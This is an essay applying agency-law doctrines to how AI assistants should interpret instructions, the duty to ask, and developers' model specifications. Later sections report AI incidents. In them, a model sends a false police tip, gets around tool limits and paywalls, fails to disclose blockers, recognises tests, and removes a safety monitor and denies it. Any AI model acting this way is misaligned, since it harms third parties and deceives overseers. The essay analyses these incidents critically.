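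"No more" could mean that the owner has enough horses, in which case a replacement would only restore the number she wanted. It could also mean that she is giving up on horses. The agent has to choose between these meanings based on what he knows of her reasons. If she gave the order while complaining about the cost of hay, he should not buy a replacement. If she needs four horses to pull a carriage for visitors, he has a much better case for buying one. An agent must read an instruction in light of its purpose and of what has happened since.

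Suppose instead that no horse dies but the agent finds one at a bargain price. A low price is a good reason to buy a horse for someone who wants one, but this owner has ruled horses out. If the agent suspects, perhaps rightly, that she would make an exception, he should tell her about the offer. He cannot set aside a clear instruction just because he disagrees with it, even if he judges horses better than she does.

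DeMott also imagines the owner giving the agent $100,000 to spend "as you see fit", and the agent buying cobras with it. Such broad words authorise purchases that the owner would not have made herself. If she has never objected to snakes and the menagerie can keep them safely, she may have to accept his choice, because she trusted his taste. But if he knows that she is terrified of snakes, or that the menagerie has nowhere to put them, he cannot reasonably believe that she wants cobras. Discretion lets the agent choose among the things the principal might want, but what he knows about her still limits that choice.

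In the hardest variation, the agent sells to a charitable buyer although he knows that the owner has a slight preference against it. On DeMott's account, the agent must follow the preference because the decision belongs to the owner. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who compared legal interpretation with the way people follow everyday instructions, would have allowed the sale.

Greenawalt's position has some appeal. An agent still has responsibilities to other people, and a sale that leaves the owner almost no worse off could do the charity a lot of good. But the agent is being generous with someone else's property. Many of the preferences an agent deals with are slight, so letting him override them for good causes gives him a lot of freedom to impose his own. He could also have asked the owner. A principal who learns that a charity would benefit may well agree, and she would then be choosing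 to be generous herself.

An American court faced a more serious version in *King v. Bankerd* (1985). Howard Bankerd had given a lawyer, Arthur King, a power of attorney to convey or sell his share of the family home on whatever terms seemed best to King. Bankerd then dropped out of contact for years, and his wife asked King for the share. King had tried and failed to find Bankerd, concluded that he no longer cared about the house, and transferred the share to her for nothing. Bankerd later reappeared and sued King.

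Maryland's highest court ruled for Bankerd. It held that even a broad power of attorney does not allow an agent to give away the principal's property unless the document says so, the power necessarily implies it, or the circumstances clearly show that the parties intended it. King's guess was not absurd, but a gift brings the principal no return. Under the official comments to section 2.02, an agent should be slow to read general language as permission for gifts, crimes or wrongs to other people.

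### Why the latest instruction prevails

A principal's present wishes prevail over earlier ones. Under section 3.10, the principal can end an agent's authority by telling the agent, even if they had agreed it would last longer. The principal may have to pay compensation for breaking the agreement, but the agent must stop. This rule does not apply to certain powers that protect someone else's interest, such as a lender's power over property that secures a loan.

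This rule makes it hard for people to bind themselves through an agent. Suppose a traveller tells a human agent in March, "Don't let me spend more than $300 a night, whatever I say later." In May he tells her to book the $1,000 room. She may remind him of the limit or stop working for him, but she has no authority to enforce it against his will. Dworkin gave Margo's earlier wishes priority because she had lost the capacity to reconsider them, whereas the traveller still has that capacity and has used it.

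Under section 3.09, authority also ends without a new instruction if circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. If the organisers moved the Indianapolis 500 to another weekend, an agent who knew that her principal was travelling only for the race should not go ahead with the booking. An agent therefore has reason to check old instructions against current facts, especially when a long time passes between the request and the act.

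Under section 3.08, a principal's loss of capacity ends an agent's authority only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. If a traveller is briefly unconscious, his agent can therefore keep managing his bookings. A written document can also let the agent's authority continue through a permanent loss of capacity, or begin when that loss occurs.

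Section 2.01 judges an agent's authority at the moment he acts, so a later letter cannot authorise an earlier act. Suppose the menagerie's agent buys a camel on Tuesday, believing the owner wants one, and on Wednesday she writes that she has always wanted one. Even if her letter is true, he had received nothing from her that supported his belief when he bought the camel, so he exceeded his authority although he guessed correctly.

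The owner can rescue the purchase through ratification, which means approving an act after the event so that it takes effect as if the agent had been authorised. Ratification is a fresh decision by the principal, and the law puts conditions on it:

- She must know the important facts. If she approves without knowing that the camel is lame, the approval does not bind her.
- She must accept the whole transaction or none of it, so she cannot keep the camel and reject the price.
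- She must act in time. If the seller withdraws first, she can no longer hold him to the deal.

The principal is also free to refuse approval, leaving the agent to deal with an angry seller and perhaps a lawsuit. An agent who relies on later approval risks his own money. A traveller may keep an unwanted $1,000 room because cancelling it would be a nuisance. His failure to complain might count as ratification between humans, but for an assistant that learns from his reactions, it is poor evidence that he wanted the room or would want another like it.

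### Loyalty limits what an instruction can mean

An agent is a fiduciary, a person whom the law requires to put someone else's interests first. Under section 8.01, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency. The next sections forbid specific kinds of disloyalty, including taking a benefit from a third party because of the agent's position, competing with the principal, and using the principal's confidential information for other purposes.

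Loyalty limits what an agent may do with his authority. Under Section 2.02, it also helps determine what that authority is, because a reasonable reading of the principal's instructions must take the agent's fiduciary duty into account. DeMott's essay explains that when an instruction has two possible readings, the agent may not choose one because it profits him. An owner who tells her agent to "sell the old van for whatever you can get" has not invited him to buy it himself for $50, although her words would cover the sale.

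An agent therefore has to read his principal's words as an ally would. The parties to a contract can each argue for the meaning that suits them, within the limits of what they had reason to know, as Joyner and Adams could when they disagreed about the word "developed". In the hotel example, suppose two rooms fit the request about equally well and the company behind the assistant earns a commission on one of them. A human agent could not use the vagueness of "best" to justify picking that room.

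The principal can consent to a conflict of interest, but section 8.06 sets strict conditions. The agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every important fact the agent knows or should know, unless the principal already knows it or does not want to know it. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a specified type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A general clause on page 30 of a company's terms of service, accepted years before the booking, would probably not meet these conditions. A notice beside the room that gives the amount of the commission comes much closer to meeting them.

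Loyalty doesn't help an agent choose between readings that are equally good for the agent. The agent has no stake in whether the traveller wants to be near the track or away from the crowds, so he needs better evidence or an answer from the traveller to know which.

### When an agent should ask

The agents in *Ireland v Livingston* could act on their own reading partly because a letter from Mauritius to Liverpool took weeks. Later, in *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Lord Justice Robert Goff explained that an agent who relies on his own reading must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. If the ambiguity is obvious on the face of the document, the agent may have to ask before acting if there is time, especially since modern communications make asking easy.

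The second American Restatement of Agency (1958) reached a similar result by shifting the risk. If an instruction was ambiguous because of facts the agent did not know, he was protected as long as he reasonably believed he was doing what the principal meant. If he should have noticed the ambiguity, he had authority only to do what the principal actually meant, except in an emergency. An agent who saw two meanings and picked one without asking was therefore responsible if he picked wrongly.

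The traveller's request for the best hotel in Speedway becomes ambiguous in this second way once the assistant sees the race-day price. The duty to ask often arises from something the agent discovers while doing the job, so even a careful agent cannot settle every question at the beginning.

Besides collecting evidence, asking can inform the principal. A traveller who reads "the race is that day, and rooms near the track cost $1,000" may change his mind about what he wants. Predicting his answer, however accurately, would not give him that information. Under section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent has reason to know the principal would want, or that are important to the agent's duties. The best question often consists mostly of such facts.

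But questions have a price. The principal delegated the task to save time and attention, and every question takes some of that back. A seller may find another buyer while the agent waits. Someone who receives 20 requests for approval a day will probably start approving them without reading, and the one that mattered will go through with the rest. An agent can also ask for the wrong reason, to protect himself from blame when he already has a good idea of the answer. None of this removes the duty, but it does explain why the law requires a reasonable reading first and a question only when that leaves real doubt. (How an assistant might weigh the cost of a question against the cost of a mistake is a matter for the next section.)

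### When no answer comes

Sometimes the agent asks and gets no answer, or has no time to ask. Under the 1958 Restatement, if an unforeseen situation arose and it was impracticable to reach the principal, the agent had emergency authority to do what he reasonably believed necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the interests in his care.

English courts have been strict about both conditions. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company was carrying tomatoes from Jersey to London when bad weather and then a strike delayed them. The tomatoes were starting to spoil, so the company sold them locally. Even if that was a sensible response to a real emergency, the company had to compensate the owner because it could have contacted him and let him decide, but had not tried.

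In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock* (1924), London fur dealers were holding skins for a merchant in Bucharest when Germany occupied Romania during the First World War. They lost contact with him and sold the skins. The judge accepted that the dealers could not have reached him, but found that they had not needed to sell, because furs keep well in cold storage. He also found that they had not acted in good faith for the merchant's benefit. Prices had been rising, which made the sale attractive to the dealers and bad for the merchant.

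Emergency authority lets an agent prevent losses but not seize opportunities. If a hotel cancels the traveller's reservation while he is out of reach, a human agent could book him an ordinary substitute. The same agent could not use emergency authority to swap a good room for a discounted suite overlooking the track. Some principals will therefore miss a bargain they would have loved, but those who mind can give their agent wider authority in advance.

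DeMott's example of a military patrol shows why the law is cautious about letting agents act on opportunities. A patrol ordered only to observe comes upon an unguarded enemy general. Capturing or killing him looks like an excellent way to help win the war, which is surely the purpose behind all the patrol's orders. But the commander may have reasons the soldiers cannot see, such as tracking the general to find his headquarters, negotiating with him in secret, or relying on the enemy not to discover the patrol.

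A purpose as general as "win the war" can justify almost any act, so the patrol can learn very little from it about what its commander wants today. The more immediate purpose of the orders, to gather information without being seen, is a much better guide. Acting on an unstated purpose is also riskier when the patrol does it to go beyond its orders than when the office worker does it to avoid damage by walking round the vase, because a mistake by the patrol can do harm that nobody authorised it to risk.

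### Applying agency law to assistants

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines the problems that arise when an agent acts for a principal. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does, has discretion over how to do it, and may serve someone else's interests. Kolt argues that all of these problems arise with AI systems, and that the usual remedies may not work well there.

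Those remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. A human agent who oversteps may lose his commission, his job or a lawsuit, so he has reason to ask when he is unsure. An AI assistant has no salary or savings to lose. Its principal can check its work, but Kolt points out that AI systems act at great speed and scale and that their decisions are hard to interpret. A manager can learn something useful about an employee by reading a few of his letters each week, but the same number may be a tiny fraction of what an assistant does in an hour.

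Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, and Deven Desai, a law professor, compared their two fields' ideas of an agent in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025). They found a close match between implied authority and what computer scientists call value alignment. In both, the agent has incomplete instructions and must do what the principal wants and no more. But they argue that computer science has paid too little attention to disclosure, loyalty and the third parties an agent deals with. A shopping assistant could satisfy every preference its user stated and still favour a seller for reasons the user never learns.

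In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), Desai and Riedl were more optimistic than Kolt about control. When an assistant books a room, its software has to communicate with the hotel's software, and designers can build limits into that exchange. For example, a payment system could refuse any charge the user has not approved. Such limits don't depend on how the assistant reads its instructions. They work best for acts that designers can define in advance, such as payments, and less well for preventing badly judged messages.

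These accounts agree that an assistant should stay within its authority and keep its principal informed. Two AI companies published evidence in the autumn of 2026 on how well their models do this. Neither company was applying agency law, but the duties that law sets are a useful standard for judging what the models did.

### Acts that nobody had forbidden

On 9 October 2026, the company behind Claude published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on actions Claude had taken during tests and the company's own use. It sorts them into four categories:

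- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year.

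The most instructive case for reading instructions involves a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included the form. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

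The model's instructions had banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny. The model's task involved using web pages, and on a literal reading it had not clearly broken any of the prohibitions. One could even argue that filling in a form was the kind of example task it was supposed to perform.

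Under section 2.02, a human agent could not defend the tip this way, because a list of forbidden acts does not authorise everything it omits, just as an order about horses does not authorise cobras. The agent would still need to reasonably believe that the principal wanted the act. The prohibitions are all obviously meant to keep the tests from affecting the outside world. A false statement to police about a killing defeats that purpose and wrongs people who never agreed to take part in a test, so few employees would need a specific rule against it.

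A limit in a tool, such as the one in the case of the web-address shorteners, is also a manifestation, because a principal can show what he wants through conduct as well as words. An employee whose company card is declined above $500 should not split a $900 purchase into two payments. Even if the employee has good reason to think the limit is a mistake, he should raise it with the employer. In the case of the data behind a fee, the restriction came from someone other than the principal, but an instruction to find the data is still not permission to avoid paying for it. The principal might have paid if the model had reported the obstacle.

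### Obstacles that nobody mentioned

An agent who stops at an obstacle has stayed within his authority, but he still has to tell the principal what went wrong. If he leaves that out and reports that the work is done, she cannot choose another way of doing it. She may also approve something she would have rejected, which is why a ratification made without knowing the important facts does not bind her.

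OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a longer safety document, covers this problem under "Blocker Deception".

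So the models got better at staying within bounds but worse at disclosure, which suggests that training for one does not automatically improve the other. Agency law also treats these as separate duties. A principal may find an omission harder to notice than an improper action. An unauthorised purchase appears on a bank statement, but a summary based on only three of the user's four files may look complete.

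OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding assistant, substantially reduced the omissions. This is encouraging because it means the models can report obstacles when told to. But a human agent must tell the principal important facts without being asked, and a principal who doesn't know a file is missing has no particular reason to ask about it. If developers put this duty in the assistant's standing instructions, users don't have to think of it themselves.

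The tests may not show how often the omissions happen in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his commentary on the system card, points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores on the other alignment tests as a decline. A model that recognises a test might report obstacles more carefully during the test than in ordinary use. For now, a principal who needs to rely on a finished task has good reason to ask what the assistant could not do.

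## What the doctrines tell an AI assistant to do

An assistant that has found the $1,000 room can book it, ask the traveller about it or leave it alone. Courts developed each doctrine for a different kind of dispute, so the doctrines don't all lead to the same choice. The table lists the usual answers to the five questions under each doctrine, and covers the reasonable person only as a standard of meaning.

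| Doctrine | Whose understanding? | At what time? | On what evidence? | With what default? | How sure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Both parties' shared meaning, or else that of the party less able to notice the misunderstanding | When they made the contract | The text and its context, though textualists admit less | Standard default rules, then reasonable terms | More likely than not |
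| Reasonable person | A reasonable listener's | When the listener heard or read the words | What the listener could see and hear | Ordinary expectations | More likely than not |
| Wills | The testator's | When the testator signed | The will and the testator's circumstances, and sometimes what he or she said | Intestacy rules | Clear and convincing evidence to correct a mistake in many American courts |
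| Substituted judgment | The patient's | When someone has to decide | Past statements, values and habits | Treatment continues, or the surrogate considers the patient's interests | Varies by state and by the patient's condition |
| Agency | The principal's, as the agent reasonably understands it | When the agent acts | The principal's words and conduct, and facts the agent knows | Steps incidental to the task | Reasonable belief, and a question if real doubt remains |

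### The hotel under each doctrine

Suppose the assistant has only the request and the price. A textualist who read the request as a contract would book the room. "In Speedway" is an express term, so a hotel in Indianapolis does not satisfy it, and the majority in *Arnold v Britton* would have applied the term even though the result was expensive. Filling in the missing price term may not help the traveller either. If a court supplied a reasonable price, as the Uniform Commercial Code does for goods, that price might well be $1,000 for a room near the track on race day.

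A reasonable listener who saw that price would doubt that the traveller had expected it. But this listener knows only what people ordinarily expect, so he cannot tell whether the traveller is a racing fan or is just visiting his aunt.

Under the law of wills, the judge would look for what the traveller had in mind when he typed the request. If he had never thought about the race, he had no intention about race-day prices, and under the rule in *Estate of Duke* the judge would leave his words as they stand. New Jersey's doctrine of probable intent would let the judge consider what the traveller would have wanted if he had known, which may well be the cheaper room. Substituted judgment addresses much the same question at the moment of booking, but it gives a good answer only if there is evidence of the traveller's tastes.

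An agent would ask him. She could also wait a while, but she could not book Indianapolis without asking, because that would disregard an express instruction.

The more the assistant knows about its principal, the less the choice of doctrine matters. If the traveller's email contains a race ticket, for example, most of these differences disappear. A contextualist, a probate judge, a surrogate and an agent would all treat the ticket as strong evidence that he wants to be near the track, and a textualist would book the room even without it.

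### Four changes to the facts

If the traveller is unreachable, the agent can't ask him what he meant, which is the best method agency law offers. The agent has to act on a reasonable reading of the request or wait, and substituted judgment becomes the natural guide to what the traveller would choose. The other doctrines give the same answers as before, since none of them depended on asking him.

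If the room is nonrefundable, the request means the same thing, but a mistake costs more. Contract law does not require stronger evidence when more money is at stake, since an ordinary civil court applies the same standard of proof to a $1,000 dispute as to a $1 million one. Substituted judgment can require stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm, as Missouri did before anyone could withdraw Nancy Cruzan's feeding tube.

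A history of cheap bookings matters under most of the doctrines, but to different degrees. In contract law, past dealings between the same parties can help explain what "best" means, but they rank below express terms, so they cannot make a booking in Speedway satisfy a request for Indianapolis. A reasonable listener would count the history only if he knew about it. A surrogate would give it much weight, after checking whether the traveller or his employer had been paying.

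Boeglin argues that an agent, and by extension an AI system, should notice what the principal seems to like, but may not disobey clear instructions because the principal's past behaviour or supposed best interests favour something else. The assistant could therefore use the traveller's thrift to choose between two hotels in Speedway, or as a reason to ask whether he would consider Indianapolis.

Finally, suppose the traveller wanted the room for relatives who would scatter his ashes near the track, and he has since died. An agent's authority ends once the agent knows of the principal's death, so the assistant should stop, even if it is sure what he wanted. His executor now decides how to spend the estate's money, which may belong to people who don't want to pay $1,000 a night. The message he typed is useful evidence of his wishes, but it is probably not a valid will. The assistant should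 pass it on to the executor and wait for instructions.

### The arithmetic behind standards of proof

A simple calculation explains why some decisions need stronger evidence than others. Let p be the probability that the principal wants the act. Wrongly acting costs A, and wrongly holding back costs B. The expected costs are:

- (1 − p) × A for acting, because the act is a mistake only if the principal doesn't want it
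- p × B for holding back, because that is a mistake only if the principal does want it

Acting is better when (1 − p) × A is less than p × B. Rearranging gives the rule:

p > A / (A + B)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the ordinary civil standard. If wrongly acting is three times as bad as wrongly holding back, the threshold rises to 75%. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio sets the threshold for a criminal conviction at 10/11, or about 91%.

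The rule also helps show where the majority and Justice Brennan disagreed in *Cruzan*. They could have agreed on the probability that Nancy Cruzan wanted to die and still reached opposite results, because Brennan thought B, the harm of keeping someone alive against her wishes, was much greater than the majority did.

Suppose a traveller who doesn't care about the race would value the hotel room at only $200. Booking it without a refund would waste $800 of his money, so A is $800. Suppose a racing fan would value it at $1,400, so missing it would cost him $400, which is B. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) The threshold is 800 / (800 + 400), or about 67%. If the traveller could cancel for free, A might be only $20, for the nuisance of cancelling, and the threshold would fall to about 5%.

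### When a question is worth its cost

Now let the assistant ask, at a cost of C for the interruption. If the answer is reliable, asking is best whenever C is less than both the expected cost of acting and the expected cost of holding back. The assistant should therefore ask if p lies between two limits:

C / B < p < 1 − C / A

Below the lower limit the assistant should hold back without asking, and above the upper limit it should act without asking. Suppose an interruption costs the traveller $5 and there is a 60% chance that he wants the nonrefundable room. The expected cost is $320 if the assistant books the room and $240 if it holds back, so it should ask.

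If he is on a flight, the assistant can leave a message and wait, but waiting costs $5 and the room he wanted may sell out before he lands. The table shows how the limits change.

| Situation | Hold back without asking if p is below | Act without asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nonrefundable, and he can answer at once | 1.25% | 99.4% |
| Free cancellation, and he can answer at once | 1.25% | 75% |
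| Nonrefundable, with a 50% chance that the room sells out before he can answer | 2.5% | 79.5% |
| Nonrefundable, and certain to sell out before he can answer | 66.7% | 66.7% |

An assistant needs less confidence to act when it cannot reach the traveller than when it can. If a $5 question would settle the matter, it is sensible to require near-certainty before acting without asking. That requirement is too strict when the assistant cannot ask and waiting means losing the room.

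Asking is never worthwhile if its cost, C, is greater than A × B / (A + B), which is about $19 for the refundable room. A surgeon in the middle of an operation would probably pay more than that to avoid being interrupted.

The calculation assumes that the principal reads the question. If one reply in ten is a careless tap on the wrong button, asking about the nonrefundable room at a 60% probability costs about $61. That is still far less than $240, but the risk of a careless reply is a good reason to state the price and the race in the question. It also helps to ask about the room itself rather than whether to follow his instructions or his past choices, since people in Ellis and Huang's experiment were poor at judging which was the better guide.

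The formula does not give an assistant authority to act. If cancellation is free and the assistant cannot reach the traveller, the formula favours booking a room he has only a 10% chance of wanting, but an agent cannot reasonably believe that her principal wants something he will probably reject. The traveller may still want a free reservation that keeps his options open, but the probability of that has to be estimated separately. Even if he does want one, hotels lose when assistants routinely hold rooms they expect to cancel, and the formula counts only the traveller's losses.

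The probability is also hard to estimate. An assistant that matched the models in Arbel and Hoffman's test with hidden contract clauses would exceed the 67% threshold on average (87%) but fall below it for people with unusual wishes (about 60%), and it would have trouble identifying those people. Evidence that the traveller is thrifty both lowers the chance that he wants the room and raises the harm of wasting his money.

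Courts avoid much of this difficulty by applying a few fixed standards, each to certain types of case. ChatGPT similarly asks permission before any consequential action. A fixed rule like this leads to some unnecessary questions, but the user can predict when the assistant will ask, and the assistant will ask even when its estimate is overconfident.

### What OpenAI wants GPT to infer

The specifications that AI developers train their models to follow contain the developers' own answers to the five questions. Kolt and colleagues note that some models also consult these specifications before they respond.

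The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgment when their instructions leave a gap.

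*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old one. OpenAI wants its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions and to consider other evidence of what the person wants. An agent has to read instructions in much the same way. If a request is ambiguous, the models should cover every possibility where they can. This is easy in a written answer. An assistant booking a hotel might also reserve refundable rooms in both Speedway and Indianapolis, but it cannot do this with nonrefundable rooms.

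GPT should also check with users when they might not endorse their own request on reflection, or when they might want a new opportunity. In DeMott's example, an agent who found a bargain horse likewise had a duty to tell the owner about it.

Under the new Spec, GPT should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and may raise those points. But it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision "as a decision the user has already made". If an assistant predicts that the traveller will regret spending $1,000, it can tell him why. If it booked Indianapolis instead, it would be treating its prediction as his decision. Some courts have blurred this distinction, as the New Jersey court did when it described the family's judgment about Karen Quinlan as her own choice.

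This approach works while the user can reconsider. For an unconscious traveller, the law of substituted judgment is more useful, including its ranking of evidence and its fallback for when the evidence is insufficient.

Law also makes an exception for people whose capacity is impaired. Boeglin discusses a 14-year-old Florida boy who told a Character.AI chatbot that he was considering suicide. The chatbot stayed in its fictional role and did not direct him to help, and he later killed himself. Boeglin argues that a human fiduciary would probably have had to recognise the boy's condition and stop playing along. Respect for a person's choices is a good reason to let a traveller overspend on a hotel, but it does not justify playing along with a suicidal child.

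### Defaults, memory and divided loyalty

The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, the application's developer and the user, in that order. Weak defaults called guidelines come last. Mowshowitz found this ranking fundamentally unchanged in 2026.

A user can override a guideline without mentioning it. In OpenAI's example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Only explicit instructions override stronger defaults. Contract law also has default rules that people can replace, and courts have to decide how clearly someone must opt out. Boeglin suggests that developers could base assistants' defaults on industry standards and polling data, ideally naming those sources in the terms of service. A default of "no room above twice the usual price" might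 suit most travellers, and a racing fan willing to pay more could change it.

A later message overrides an earlier one with the same authority, as a principal's latest instruction does in agency law. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the October 2025 Spec tells the model to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, considering how much time has passed. A price limit the user set the previous evening would therefore normally still apply.

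The assistant may no longer have access to that limit. According to the same document, ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations, keeping the newest and most relevant material, and users may not know what it has dropped. Human agents forget things too, but their principals can better predict what they will forget. An assistant about to spend $1,000 could repeat the limits it is working under, so the traveller can notice if one is missing.

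The 2026 version adds several pages on using past conversations. As Mowshowitz summarises them, GPT should adapt to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the request. This is close to Boeglin's view of revealed preferences and to the contract rule that express terms outrank earlier dealings.

Ranking developers above users is harder to reconcile with agency law. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that users may be unaware of a developer's instructions and may have different goals from the developer. A human agent acting for two parties would have to disclose such a conflict and get consent. Sometimes the assistant is not the user's agent at all. In late 2023, the makeup brand Iconic London had a chatbot that haggled with shoppers over prices, and Boeglin expects such a bot to serve mainly the brand. A traveller who asks a hotel chain's assistant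 for the "best hotel" needs to know whether it serves him or the chain, because the answer may be very different.

### Unstated limits

The October 2025 Spec gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop", and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, OpenAI wanted models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask where appropriate. It also wanted them to take extra care with steps that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. These precautions correspond roughly to p and A in the formula, although OpenAI did not express them as numbers.

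In 2026, OpenAI moved the Spec's section on controlling side effects from the fixed rules to the level that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. Agency law suggests that a user can accept the risk of losing his own files but cannot authorise an agent to damage a stranger's. Some fixed rules still protect other people, such as the rules against breaking the law and exposing private information.

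OpenAI added a fixed rule that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if its task seems to be a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. Human agents rarely need such a rule because they rarely suspect that their work is simulated or a test. Mowshowitz sensibly asks why the rule covers only side effects, since the intended effects may also be real. The new Spec also forbids GPT to get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step, a workaround that a principal would not accept from a human agent.

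A very broad purpose is a risky guide to unstated wishes, as DeMott's example of the military patrol showed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* deals with this by making the benefit of humanity the company's goal, not one for models to pursue on their own initiative. Models should follow the chain of command and use the Spec's preamble only when it is unclear how to apply the rest of the Spec. Courts similarly use a contract's main purpose to choose between readings of a clause.

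### Rules, character and hard cases

Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude to read. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on what it wants Claude to be, and aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Law uses both methods. A rule such as the two-witness requirement for a will is easy to check, but it can invalidate a will even when the person's wishes are clear. A standard such as reasonable care adapts to new situations, but it depends on the judgment of whoever applies it. An assistant trained mainly on character may cope better with a situation nobody mentioned, while one trained mainly on rules should be easier for its principal to predict.

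Neither company has anything quite like a body of decided cases. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Spec is that many of its new examples have an answer that is obvious for several reasons, so they don't show what to do when those reasons conflict. Reported court cases tend to be harder, because people often settle disputes with obvious answers. *Arnold v Britton* is useful partly because Lord Carnwath wrote a good argument for the losing side. A developer could publish similarly hard examples, such as a $1,000 room and inconclusive evidence that the traveller likes racing, with the strongest argument for each choice.

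Standards of proof would also be useful to AI developers. According to Mowshowitz's summary, GPT is supposed to seek clarification "as needed", which doesn't specify how much doubt warrants a question. A developer could require near-certainty about what the user wants for irreversible purchases and much less for free reservations, then test whether its models follow those standards.

### From written rules to behaviour

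Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as described. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models did "not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin quotes the same admission a year later. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow the Spec.

Incidents in real use suggest that AI assistants still have trouble with unstated limits. According to Constantin, the week before OpenAI published the new Spec, it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false homicide tip under instructions that did not mention forms. The companies looked for such cases and chose which to describe, so the cases show that these failures happen but not how often.

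Training may be part of the reason. Boeglin points out that if developers reward an assistant only for completed bookings, it will maximise completed bookings. In the formula, such a reward makes A zero, so the assistant learns to book even when the traveller is very unlikely to want the room. If the assistant also loses reward whenever it interrupts someone, it learns to avoid questions worth asking.

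Boeglin would base the reward on the customer's satisfaction after the trip. This is better, although a traveller may enjoy the race and never learn that an equally good room cost $800 less. Boeglin also points to disgorgement, a legal remedy that takes away everything a wrongdoer gained. In training, an unauthorised booking would then earn no reward, even if the traveller likes the room.

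## The argument for borrowing from law and the objections to it

The case for teaching legal methods to assistants, as writers such as Nay and Boeglin make it, rests on four premises:

1. An assistant faces the same problem as a court or a human agent, because it has to work out what someone wants from incomplete evidence.
2. Legal methods handle that problem well.
3. The methods would still work outside legal institutions.
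4. AI systems can apply them.

The argument does not need every doctrine to pass. A developer could adopt an agent's duty to ask and ignore the parol evidence rule.

### Boeglin's defence of law as a model

Boeglin first argues that building a system on legal norms helps developers keep it out of legal trouble, which they have to do anyway. He also considers law workable, learnable and legitimate.

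Law is workable because courts and legislatures have revised it for centuries in response to real disputes, and because courts have to reach decisions. Philosophers can debate indefinitely whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but a judge would have to rule on whether diverting it was lawful. Law is learnable because statutes and reported cases contain a huge number of worked examples, and because lawyers agree about what is legal more than people agree about what is right. It is legitimate because, in a democracy, it has a better claim than any rival set of rules to settle disagreements about values.

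The law's legitimacy matters less when an assistant is only trying to understand its principal. Democratic approval is a good reason to obey the laws against fraud, but it doesn't help an assistant work out whether this traveller likes motor racing. Judges also made much of the law of interpretation, and Boeglin accepts that the claim to legitimacy is strongest for statutes.

He answers four objections.

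- **Law is flawed.** Critics think it protects people who already have money and power. Boeglin replies that the remedy is to reform the law for everyone, and that some set of norms has to guide AI in any case.
- **Law is incomplete.** It forbids some acts without showing how to choose among the rest. Boeglin expects AI systems to act mostly on someone's behalf, so they can often leave the remaining choices to that person.
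- **Law is burdensome.** Nobody could comply perfectly with the hundreds of thousands of American laws and regulatory provisions. Boeglin would have AI systems concentrate on serious risks of breaking laws that authorities regularly enforce.
- **Law is human-centred.** Agents must avoid conflicts of interest because people are tempted by money, and software need not be. Boeglin would keep the rule because the company behind the software may be tempted.

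The law professor Julie Cohen makes a deeper version of the last objection. She argues that a fiduciary relationship depends on people being able to know and understand one another, and that the speed and scale of large technology companies remove that ability. Boeglin concedes that such arguments are not easy to dismiss and that some legal concepts may fit AI badly.

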